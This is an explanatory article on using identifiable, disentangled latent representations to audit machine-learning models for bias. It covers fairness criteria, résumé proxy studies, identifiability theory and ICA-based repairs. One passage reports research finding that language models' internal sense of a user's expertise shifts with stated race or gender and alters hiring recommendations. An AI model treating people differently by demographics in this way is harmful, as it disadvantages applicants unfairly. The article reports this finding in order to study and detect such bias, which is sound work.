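# Identifiable latent representations as a tool for bias audits and fairness checks

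## What a bias audit looks for and why latent factors might help

A bias audit examines whether a model's decisions about people depend improperly on a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age. Audits cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or interprets medical scans. They usually compare the model's outputs across groups, such as how often it accepts women and men, or how often it errs on patients of different races.

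An auditor can also look inside the model. A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, called a representation, before it produces a prediction. Under some conditions, the entries of that vector may correspond to separate factors that shaped the input, such as the pose of a face or the age of a patient. An auditor who found the entry that encodes a person's sex could then check whether the prediction depends on it.

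### A hiring model that receives neither sex nor race

Employers who screen résumés with language models commonly remove names and contact details first. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much demographic information remains. They had a language model write a neutral résumé for each of 100 real job descriptions from Singapore, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The added details pointed to one of four ethnicities (for example, Mandarin or Tamil) and one of two genders (building custom PCs or baking pastries), while the qualifications stayed the same.

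Eighteen language models then guessed the applicants' groups. Their F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy and reach 1 when every guess is right, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score was 0.972 on the full résumés, barely changed when the hobbies, volunteering and activities were removed, and fell to 0.130 when the languages were removed too. The hiring decisions also favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

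A language or a hobby acts here as a proxy, an input that lets a model infer a sensitive attribute without being one itself. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard American example, the ZIP code, and points out that deleting the ethnicity column from a dataset achieves little if the address remains.

Tan and colleagues picked their markers from common stereotypes, so the high recovery was partly due to the design. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, planted no markers. They had several language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles under 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple word-count classifier could still reliably separate the résumés written for male names from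 those written for female names, because the models had chosen slightly different gender-neutral words for each. Ethnicity was only weakly detectable.

A proxy can also carry legitimate information. Knowing Tamil, for example, is a qualification for a Tamil interpreter, and Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) sorts attributes by how well each one alone predicts the label and how well a model can detect it in the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, unless it is causally relevant to the task, in which case the model should use it. A dependence is spurious, and therefore a problem, when the model relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it.

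### Demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness

Write A for the sensitive attribute, Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant is qualified) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it shortlists the applicant). Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

In American employment practice, the "four-fifths rule" requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule.

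Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares like with like. The acceptance rate must match among the qualified, and must match again among the unqualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 20 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. Two hypothetical screeners show how much the fairness criteria can conflict.

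| Applicants | Screener A shortlists | Screener B shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 qualified women | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| 80 unqualified women | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |
| 60 qualified men | 48 (80%) | 40 (67%) |
| 40 unqualified men | 4 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

Screener A satisfies equalized odds, since qualified applicants have an 80% chance of being shortlisted and unqualified ones a 10% chance, whatever their sex. But it shortlists 24 women and 52 men, which fails demographic parity and, at a ratio of 0.46, the four-fifths rule. Screener B satisfies demographic parity by shortlisting 40 of each, but it picks the women at random while choosing the men carefully. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for allowing this. They added that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is correlated with group. Here, a perfect screener would shortlist 20 women and 60 men.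 Equalized odds, however, assumes that Y is accurate. If past managers decided unfairly who counted as qualified, a model can pass by matching their decisions equally well in both groups.

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction for each person to be the same as it would have been had that person's sensitive attribute been different.

### What a comparison of outputs leaves out

Tan and colleagues knew which group each résumé represented because they had created the résumés. Auditors of live systems often lack this information. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, faced this problem when auditing collections of face images, which are too expensive to label by hand at scale. They used neural networks to predict gender, age and skin type, and then had to modify the standard statistical tests to account for the networks' errors. Some of the hand labels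 were also unreliable, and the researchers merged two neighbouring skin types because three annotators so rarely agreed on them.

A comparison across groups can reveal only the differences the auditor thought to check. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method that searches an image classifier's internal activations for spurious concepts without using bias labels. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the concepts it found were only weakly correlated with the annotated gender attribute, yet acting on them improved the fairness metrics. Something other than the annotated attribute was apparently affecting the classifier's decisions, but an auditor could not identify it from the improved metrics alone.

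The most fundamental limit concerns causes. Hardt and colleagues proved it with two constructed lending scenarios. In both, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is +1 if the borrower repays and −1 if they default.

In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment depend directly on group membership A, with log-odds of 2A. The lender also has a financial record X₂, equal to Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Observing X₂ adds 2X₂ to the log-odds, for a total of 2(A + X₂), so the most accurate score is R = A + X₂. If two people have the same financial record, the one whose group has the lower value of A gets a lower score.

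In the income scenario, repayment depends on income X₃ alone, with log-odds 2X₃, and the most accurate score is R = X₃. Group is associated with repayment only because incomes differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income within each group to equal the distribution of A + X₂ in the profiling scenario. The joint distribution of A, Y and R is therefore identical in the two scenarios. Any test that uses only these three quantities must give the same result for both, even though many people would call one score discriminatory and hesitate to say the same of the other.

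### Encoded, used, unfair

Looking inside a model lets an auditor ask whether the model encodes an attribute, whether it uses that attribute, and whether the use is unfair, instead of asking only whether the model is biased. The encoder f turns an input x into a representation z = f(x), and a further function h turns z into a prediction ŷ = h(z). An attribute is encoded if a classifier can predict it from z, and it is used if that encoded information changes ŷ. Whether its use is unfair depends on the task and on facts about the world that neither f nor h contains.

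Encoding is the easiest to establish and the least informative. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, meaning that they would rank a random patient of the given race above a random patient of another 91 to 99% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Radiologists had generally thought this impossible. But Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability was "not the issue of importance"; they worried about what a deployed model might do with it. There is also a mathematical reason to expect encoding almost everywhere. Cerrato and colleagues prove that if every layer of a deterministic network maps different inputs to different outputs, no layer loses any information about the sensitive attribute. The theorem does not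 apply to networks with random noise, coarse rounding or certain common activation functions.

To show that a model uses an attribute in its predictions, an auditor has to alter the representation and check whether the prediction changes. *BiasFlow* (2026) distinguishes these interventional probes from observational ones, which measure what a representation contains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, made both kinds of measurement on the same networks, using 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. Sex was easy to predict from the representations, with an AUC of 0.942. But when the researchers removed the linearly encoded information about sex and retrained the classifiers that detect chest abnormalities, average AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774,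 but removing it in the same way lowered average AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

Subtracting race lowered the classifiers' AUC by only 0.0015. Their AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups, and subtracting race barely changed that gap. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the abnormalities occur and appear across groups. Their measure covers only what a linear classifier can use. After the subtraction, a small neural network still recovered sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91, so a more flexible predictor might have used information that the linear one did not. Even so, the results show that a linear classifier may barely use an attribute that is strongly encoded, and that a large gap between groups can persist even then.

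### The case for latent factors

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that helped generate the data. A photograph of a face depends on pose, lighting, age and many other factors that the image file doesn't record separately. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes disentangled representations as capturing these underlying factors. Ideally, each coordinate of the representation z varies with only one factor.

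The strongest case for using identifiable latent representations in audits assumes that training recovers the factors that really generated the data. An auditor could then go through the coordinates one by one, find those for sex, accent or hospital, and measure how the prediction responds to each. A small labeled sample would be enough to identify a coordinate, so the shortage of labels would matter less. The coordinates would include spurious factors that nobody had listed. The auditor could also tell the profiling lender from the income lender, because only the profiling lender's score would respond to a group factor when income and financial record stay fixed.

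Some evidence supports parts of this. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) applied a simple unmixing step to a large network for microscope images of cells. The step separated real biological variation from batch effects, which are technical differences between laboratory runs. Batch effects are the kind of spurious factor an auditor hopes to isolate.

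Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give a reason for audits to examine a model's activations as well as its outputs. In each of three language models, they found a direction in the activations that tracks how expert the user appears to be. Stating a different race or gender in the prompt could shift the user's position along that direction while the reading level of the model's answers hardly changed. The direction also affected hiring recommendations. In a test with 111 résumés for an IT job, Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates, and pushing its activations up or down the direction moved the rate to 74.6% or 24.8%. The demographic shifts are less clear-cut than this effect. The paper reports no significant gender or race differences when results are averaged over occupations, but it finds significant differences within particular occupations.

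Hardt and colleagues' scenarios also raise a problem for this programme. Even with all the features, the auditor finds that X₃ equals A + X₂ exactly, and can't tell from the data whether the world contains a group factor and a financial record or just an income. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the features add no insight until someone attaches meaning to them or makes causal assumptions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), which deals with the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, describes the same difficulty in terms of identifiability. Without identifiability, several latent representations could fit the same observations, and nothing guarantees that the learned one is correct.

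An audit through latent factors therefore needs each of these steps to hold:

1. Recovery. The coordinates must match the factors that generated the data. It is not enough that repeated training runs agree with one another, since they may agree on the wrong mixture. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* concedes that one bias may be spread over several directions, and suppressing those can damage useful information.
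2. Naming. Someone must give the coordinate its correct meaning. A coordinate labelled "sex" might really follow hair length.
3. Use. The prediction must be shown to change with the coordinate, since encoding alone leaves this open.
4. Intervention. Changing the coordinate must produce a case that could exist, with the other circumstances held fixed. For a résumé it is far from obvious whether the hobbies should change along with the applicant's sex.
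5. Judgement. Someone must decide whether the dependence is improper for this task, as reliance on Tamil would be for most jobs and would not be for an interpreter's.

Auditors can attempt some of these steps without the others. Fuentes and Mueller wrote sentences typical of experts and of novices, averaged the activations for each set and took the difference between the two averages, without recovering a full set of factors. This shortcut may be enough when an auditor already knows which attribute to look for and can write or collect examples of it. Identifiability has more to offer when examples are missing or nobody has thought of the attribute yet.

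## When the data determine the latent factors

If different sets of factors fit the data equally well, as in the two lending scenarios, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the factors. A statistical model is identifiable when this cannot happen. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) formally defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data.

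A coin example shows when data can determine a model's parameters. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will reveal it. But suppose a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

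### Identifiability up to a class of transformations

Neural networks almost never meet the strict definition. Researchers therefore use a weaker one, which requires that any two solutions that fit the data differ only by a transformation from a stated class. That class determines what an auditor can infer from the representation.

| Solutions may differ by | What stays the same | What an auditor can read |
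|---|---|---|
| Permutation and sign | Each coordinate, apart from its position and direction | Single coordinates: one may follow sex, and the auditor can vary it alone |
| Rotation | Distances and angles between cases | Which cases the model treats as similar, but nothing from a single coordinate |
| Any invertible linear map | Whatever a linear probe can predict | Whether an attribute is linearly encoded, but not which cases are close together |
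| Any invertible map | Only the information itself | Whether some sufficiently flexible classifier could predict the attribute |

Rotating the latent coordinates can ruin an audit that examines them one by one, but it does not harm an audit that trains a probe on all of them together.

### A rotation that creates a false finding of bias

Suppose two factors shape an applicant's file: the applicant's qualification q and a group trait g. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Define two other coordinates:

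u = (q + g)/√2 and v = (q − g)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair (u, v) has the same distribution as the pair (q, g). For any model that builds the file from q and g, there is a second model that builds it from u and v by first computing q = (u + v)/√2 and g = (u − v)/√2. The two models assign the same probability to every possible file, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

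Suppose the hiring score equals q, so it does not depend on the group trait. Its correlation with u is still 1/√2, or about 0.71. Applicants with u = 1 score 0.71 on average, and applicants with u = −1 score −0.71. Raising u by one while holding v fixed also raises the score by 0.71, so an experiment on the representation would seem to confirm the correlation. An auditor who mistakes u for the group trait will report a bias that does not exist.

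An auditor can just as easily make the opposite error and clear a biased model. A score equal to u rewards the group trait as much as qualification, but an auditor who mistakes u for qualification and v for the group trait will find no correlation between the score and v.

Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this problem to classical factor analysis, where statisticians have known it for decades as the indeterminacy of factor rotation. The joint density of independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it.

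Other distributions lack this symmetry. If q and g are uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, u reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when q and g are both at their maximum, and then v must be 0. So u and v are uncorrelated but no longer independent, and an analyst can rule them out. Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this by looking for the directions in which the data are least normal, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves. ICA rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) summarises it, two different mixtures of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both is normal.

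ICA can recover latent factors if they are independent, the data are a linear mixture of them, and at most one is normally distributed. Under these conditions, it could recover both a normally distributed qualification and a two-valued group trait. Sex and race are not normally distributed, so they fit the last condition. But photographs and résumés are not linear mixtures of the factors that auditors care about.

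### Why nonlinear recovery fails without further assumptions

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be any nonlinear function. The Darmois construction, for example, builds such solutions using only percentiles.

Two observed variables, such as an applicant's test score and years of experience, can be converted into two independent "factors" regardless of how the data were generated. The first factor is the applicant's percentile on the test, and the second is the applicant's percentile for experience among people with the same test score. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, they are independent of each other, and together they determine the original data exactly, so they pass every test for independent factors. Starting with experience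 instead gives a different pair that passes equally well, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, on independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed directly at disentanglement. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors z, they construct a second set that has the same distribution but mixes all of the originals. The proof has four steps:

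1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each percentile into a standard normal value.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. As with q and g, the distribution does not change.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, so that each coordinate regains its original distribution.

Changing one original factor now changes every new one. A decoder can undo the whole operation before it generates the data, so both sets of factors fit the data equally well. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other, and an algorithm given only the data cannot determine which set is real. The same problem arises with non-normal factors, because steps 1 and 2 make any continuous factor normal before the rotation.

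The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data might have structure that favours the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally converge on them. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues used six methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

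A developer could accept that if the good runs could be identified, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to do so without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings that had worked best on one dataset and metric matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time when applied to another dataset and metric.

### Extra information that restores identifiability

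**Auxiliary variables.** Suppose the auditor also knows the year of each application, and that the spread of qualifications changed between years. In the first year q and g both have variance 1, and in the second the variance of q rises to 4 while that of g stays at 1. The covariance of u and v is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. The true factors q and g are independent in both years, so the data now support them over u and v.

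Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a method called the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a few random latent variables and learns to reconstruct the data from them. Khemakhem and colleagues first proved that the ordinary version, which assumes one fixed distribution for the latent variables, is never identifiable. The iVAE adds an observed variable w, such as a year, a hospital or a class label, and works as follows:

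1. Given w, the factors are independent, and the distribution of each one depends on w.
2. An unknown function, which never maps two sets of factors to the same output, turns the factors into data. Random noise may be added on top.
3. Training adjusts the network until the observed data are as probable as possible for every value of w.

If w changes the factors in enough different ways, training recovers them up to an invertible linear map, after a separate transformation of each factor. If w changes more than the factors' means, the linear map usually reduces to a permutation. The two-year example shows why changing only the means is not enough. If only the mean of q had changed, u and v would have remained independent in each year, and the rotation would still have fit the data. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE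 in which only the means vary.

An auditor can check that w was recorded and that the data differ across its values, but not that the true factors are independent given w, because nobody observes those factors. The auditor can test whether the recovered coordinates are independent within each year, but passing that test is weak evidence, since training pushes them towards independence. In many audits there is reason to doubt the assumption, because income and race may well be correlated within a single year and city. The guarantee also requires ideal training. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the conditions, which include infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and an optimiser that reaches the global maximum.

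**Paired views.** The data come in pairs that share some factors and differ in others. If two files have the same q but different g, only g changes in the true coordinates, whereas u and v both change. A method that prefers the fewest changes will therefore choose q and g. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, proposes an identifiable, weakly supervised setting of this kind that does not require observing the factors.

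Auditors can make such pairs for text, as with the Singapore résumés, in which the qualifications stayed fixed while the hobbies and languages changed. An auditor can read both versions to check whether anything else differs. Natural pairs are less useful. Two X-rays of one patient always share the patient's sex and race, so they can help separate these attributes from the patient's position in the scanner but not from each other.

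An intervention changes one factor throughout a group of cases and leaves the causes of the other factors unchanged. If an experimenter could set g to 0 for everyone, u and v would become identical, and we could detect the rotated solution. Biologists can approximate this by switching off a gene in a dish of cells. They can verify which gene they targeted, but not that only one latent factor responded. Auditors can edit an applicant's file but cannot assign the applicant a different sex or upbringing.

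In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied networks trained to predict labels from data. They assume that the labels depend on the latent factors through a certain number of independent directions. A network representation at least that wide recovers the directions up to a linear map, while a narrower one generally distorts them nonlinearly. In simulations with eight directions, a nonlinear encoder fitted better than a linear one at widths of 2, 4 and 6, but not at 8.

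Zhou and Klindt recover single factors from a linear mixture by adding the assumption that at most k factors are active in any one case. The difference between two such cases has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the mixture never maps such a difference to zero, different cases always produce different outputs, and a search for the sparsest explanation finds the right one. They offer this as a reason why sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations in terms of a few active features, often work. They also prove that, for non-negative factors, each neuron follows one factor if activations cannot be negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as many neurons as factors.

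An auditor can count how many learned features are active in each case, but the true k and the true mixture are unknown. Sparsity is plausible for specific content, such as a mention of a chess club, but much less so for age or skin tone, which are present in every photograph of a face.

### Near-identifiability without extra information

Nelson and colleagues start from a different kind of assumption, which limits how much the network may stretch or shrink distances. They also separate two claims that earlier work often ran together. Let f₁ and f₂ be the encoders from two training runs that both reach the lowest possible loss. The representation is *statistically* identifiable within a tolerance ε if some allowed transformation T makes them agree on practically every input:

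‖f₁(x) − T(f₂(x))‖ ≤ ε

It is *structurally* identifiable if every such encoder f agrees in the same way with the true factors s(x):

‖T(f(x)) − s(x)‖ ≤ ε

The tolerance makes the definitions usable for real networks, which never agree perfectly.

Their first theorem concerns intermediate layers. Call the part of the network after the chosen layer the decoder. Suppose the decoder changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L, and never maps two points to one. The argument then runs:

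1. Both runs produce the same outputs, for instance because only one function minimises the average squared error.
2. Running the first decoder forwards and the second one backwards therefore translates the first representation into the second.
3. This translation changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)².
4. A map that preserves all distances is a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift. A map that nearly preserves them lies close to a rigid motion.

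The resulting tolerance is ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between any two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8. If the decoder distorts distances by at most 1% (L = 0.01), then ε = 2.7Δ, so the theorem would allow the two runs to differ by more than the full width of the representation. For ε to be a tenth of Δ, L would have to be about 0.000014. The theorem gives a reason why low distortion should help, but it guarantees very little for a realistic network.

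For classifiers and language models, Nelson and colleagues build on an earlier result that the last layer before the output is identifiable up to a linear map if the labels are varied enough. A layer with D dimensions needs at least D + 1 labels. Language models choose among tens of thousands of next tokens, so they can meet this condition. A hiring model that outputs only "shortlist" or "reject" has two labels, enough to identify only one dimension, the score. Zhou and Klindt's theorem has the same limit. An auditor of the hiring model would need a representation from a network trained on a task with more varied labels.

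#### Independent component analysis as a repair

When runs agree only up to a rigid motion, individual coordinates still have no meaning. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem shows that ICA can fix this. The analyst first whitens the representation, rescaling it so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then applies ICA to choose the rotation. If ICA converges to a clear optimum, the runs agree up to the order and sign of their coordinates, within a new tolerance of Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ are constants.

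The repair was partial on trained networks. Nelson and colleagues measured the average mismatch between pairs of models as a fraction of Δ. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 when they matched coordinates one to one and 0.150 after the best possible rotation. ICA, which uses no information from the other model, reduced it to 0.202, achieving 25% of the possible improvement. The best result was 59%, for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

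The third theorem moves from statistical to structural identifiability, which requires much stronger assumptions. The true factors must be independent and non-normal, the network must reconstruct its input perfectly, and the real process that turns factors into data must nearly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square on a black background, where a slight move to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. But the theorem also puts all factors on the same scale, so a typical change in any of them must alter the data by about the same amount. Lighting and earrings in a portrait would not meet this condition, because lighting affects almost every pixel and an earring affects only a few.

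Tests with known factors gave mixed results. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the score for how well each coordinate follows a single factor from 0.34 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. On photographs of a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.44. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which an auditor could not do.

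#### The cell-microscopy result

The most realistic test used microscope images of cells and OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder. A classifier had to distinguish cells in which researchers had disabled a gene from 22,062 untreated controls, on plates not used in training. Each plate has its own batch effects, so a classifier that relies on them does badly on new plates. The table gives the AUC for three of the six genes. The last column shows how much higher the AUC was with the most useful quarter of the coordinates than with the other three quarters, so 0.386 means 38.6% higher.

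| Representation | EIF3H | MTOR | PLK1 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.682 | 0.663 | 0.803 | 0.163 |
| Whitened | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.332 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.749 | 0.705 | 0.815 | 0.386 |
| Whitened, then a random rotation | 0.725 | 0.679 | 0.792 | 0.287 |

ICA gave the best AUC for all six genes without using plate or treatment labels. The average gain was a modest 0.042, of which whitening alone accounted for 0.027. The experiment shows that the new coordinates generalise better to unseen plates, but it cannot show that any of them matches a real biological factor, because the true factors in these images are unknown.

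#### Checking the assumptions on real data

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their distance assumption is hard to test. An auditor could check some of the other assumptions more fully than others.

| Assumption | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| Separate runs give the same outputs | Yes, if the auditor can retrain the model |
| The decoder barely distorts distances | Partly. An auditor can measure distortion at sampled points, but the theorem depends on the worst point |
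| The representations fill a region without gaps or dents | Partly. Separate clusters for women and men would already violate it |
| ICA reaches a clear optimum | Largely, by repeating it from different starting points |
| The network reconstructs its input perfectly | Yes, and real networks generally fail |
| The true factors are independent and non-normal | Only for factors with labels |
| The real process barely distorts distances | No, except in simulations where the factors are known |

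The first four conditions concern agreement between runs. The theorem adds the last three to recover the true factors, and an auditor cannot confirm any of those three for an ordinary dataset of photographs or résumés.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

An auditor who retrains a model five times and finds the same coordinates each time has not shown that they are correct. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and analysts fit a straight line. With enough data, they all get a slope of 1, but the true slope rises from 0 to 2 and equals 1 only at the midpoint.

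The same thing can happen with q and g. Suppose past discrimination has left them with a correlation of 0.3. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated directions with the most variance, then returns u and v on every large sample, apart from their signs, because u has variance 1.3 and v has variance 0.7. A score equal to q has a correlation of 0.81 with u, compared with 0.3 for the group trait itself. The runs agree because they all rely on the false assumption that the factors are uncorrelated.

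Nelson and colleagues' own experiments show that models can agree with each other without being accurate. They trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoders could distort distances. The pairs with the least distortion agreed best, even though their reconstructions were imperfect, and perfect reconstruction is one of the conditions for recovering the true factors.

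Agreement between training runs does not prove that their representations are accurate, but disagreement can prove that at least one is inaccurate. If, up to a rotation, two representations are each within δ of the true factors, they must be within 2δ of each other. A larger mismatch therefore proves that at least one of them is more than δ from the true factors.

Labels allow a more direct test. Locatello reports that labels for 0.01 to 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and select disentangled models on the seven image datasets. An auditor who knows the sex or age of a few hundred people can likewise check whether a coordinate varies with that attribute. The auditor can't run this check for a factor nobody has thought of, because it has no labels.

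## Do disentangled representations give fairer predictions?

A developer may not need to recover the factors exactly. A representation that separates them only partly could still make it easier to predict one factor without relying on another. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on thousands of models.

In this setting, an image x depends on several independent factors, including the target y and the sensitive factor s. A network first learns a representation r(x) from unlabelled images, and a classifier then learns to predict y from r(x) using only labels for y. Neither model receives the value of s or any indication that s is sensitive. This matches the situation of organisations that do not record sensitive attributes for privacy reasons. The fairness criterion is demographic parity across the values of s.

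### Unfair predictions from independent factors

Because y and s are independent, a classifier that always predicted y correctly would satisfy demographic parity. But Locatello and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a classifier that has to guess can violate demographic parity even if its probabilities are exactly right given the input, meaning p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x). Their proof is a single example, in which y and s are each 0 or 1 and the input is x = min(y, s).

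Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 for each combination of y (qualified or not) and s (group 1 or group 0). The software can read certificates only from group 1's school system, so it finds a certificate (x = 1) only for qualified members of group 1. Of the 300 applicants without a readable certificate, 100 are qualified. The correct probability of being qualified is therefore 1/3 for each of the 300, and the predictor shortlists a third of them at random.

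| Group | Certificate readable | Not readable | Shortlisted on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (200 people) | 100, all shortlisted | 100, a third shortlisted | 133 (67%) |
| Group 0 (200 people) | 0 | 200, a third shortlisted | 67 (33%) |

Both groups contain 100 qualified people. A predictor that shortlisted only applicants with a probability above one half would be right 75% of the time instead of 67%, and would shortlist half of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

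Locatello and colleagues warn that disentanglement may not help in such a case. A qualified applicant from group 0 has the same file as an unqualified one, and no representation can separate identical files. The iVAE's guarantee doesn't cover such data because it requires that different factors never produce the same output.

Disentanglement helps more when the input contains the necessary information but the classifier has trouble extracting it. If one coordinate depends only on y and another only on s, the best predictor of y can ignore the second. Consider again the independent factors q (qualification) and g (group trait), and their rotated versions u and v. Suppose a decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, has to predict whether q is positive. Given q and g, it needs only one split, at q = 0, and accepts half the applicants in each group. Given u and v, a single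 split at u = 0 accepts everyone with q > −g, which is 84% of the applicants with g = 1 and 16% of those with g = −1. More splits would shrink the gap. A linear classifier could recover q by adding u and v, so the benefit depends on the classifier as well as the representation.

### How to score unfairness and disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues measure unfairness by comparing the predictions at each value of s with the predictions overall:

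unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s))

|S| is the number of values s can take. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the certificate example, the overall rate is 1/2 and the group rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so each group is 1/6 away and the score is 1/6. With two equally large groups and a yes-or-no decision, the gap between the groups is twice the score.

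There is no agreed measure of disentanglement. The study used six, listed here from the strongest to the weakest correlation with fairness.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| DCI Disentanglement | Whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor, judged by a random forest |
| Mutual Information Gap (MIG) | For each factor, how much more information the best coordinate has about it than the second best |
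| BetaVAE score | Whether a linear classifier can tell from the representation which factor the experimenter held fixed |
| FactorVAE score | The same, using only how much each coordinate varies and a majority vote |
| SAP score | For each factor, the gap in prediction error between the two best coordinates |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate shares information with at most one factor |

The scores can disagree in ways that matter to an auditor. If a network stored a person's sex in two identical coordinates, Modularity could be perfect while the MIG for sex would be zero. An auditor who changed only one copy would miss the other's effect on the prediction. All six scores also require the true values of the factors, which are usually unavailable outside benchmark datasets.

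### Results from 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues reused the 12,600 models that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues had trained on seven image datasets for their 2018 study. For each model, they used every pair of factors as the target and sensitive factor. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target, which gave more than 90,000 predictors. They then averaged each representation's unfairness over all the tasks.

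Unfairness reached 15 to 25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the factors were independent. It also varied widely between representations of the same data. All the disentanglement scores except Modularity correlated consistently with lower unfairness.

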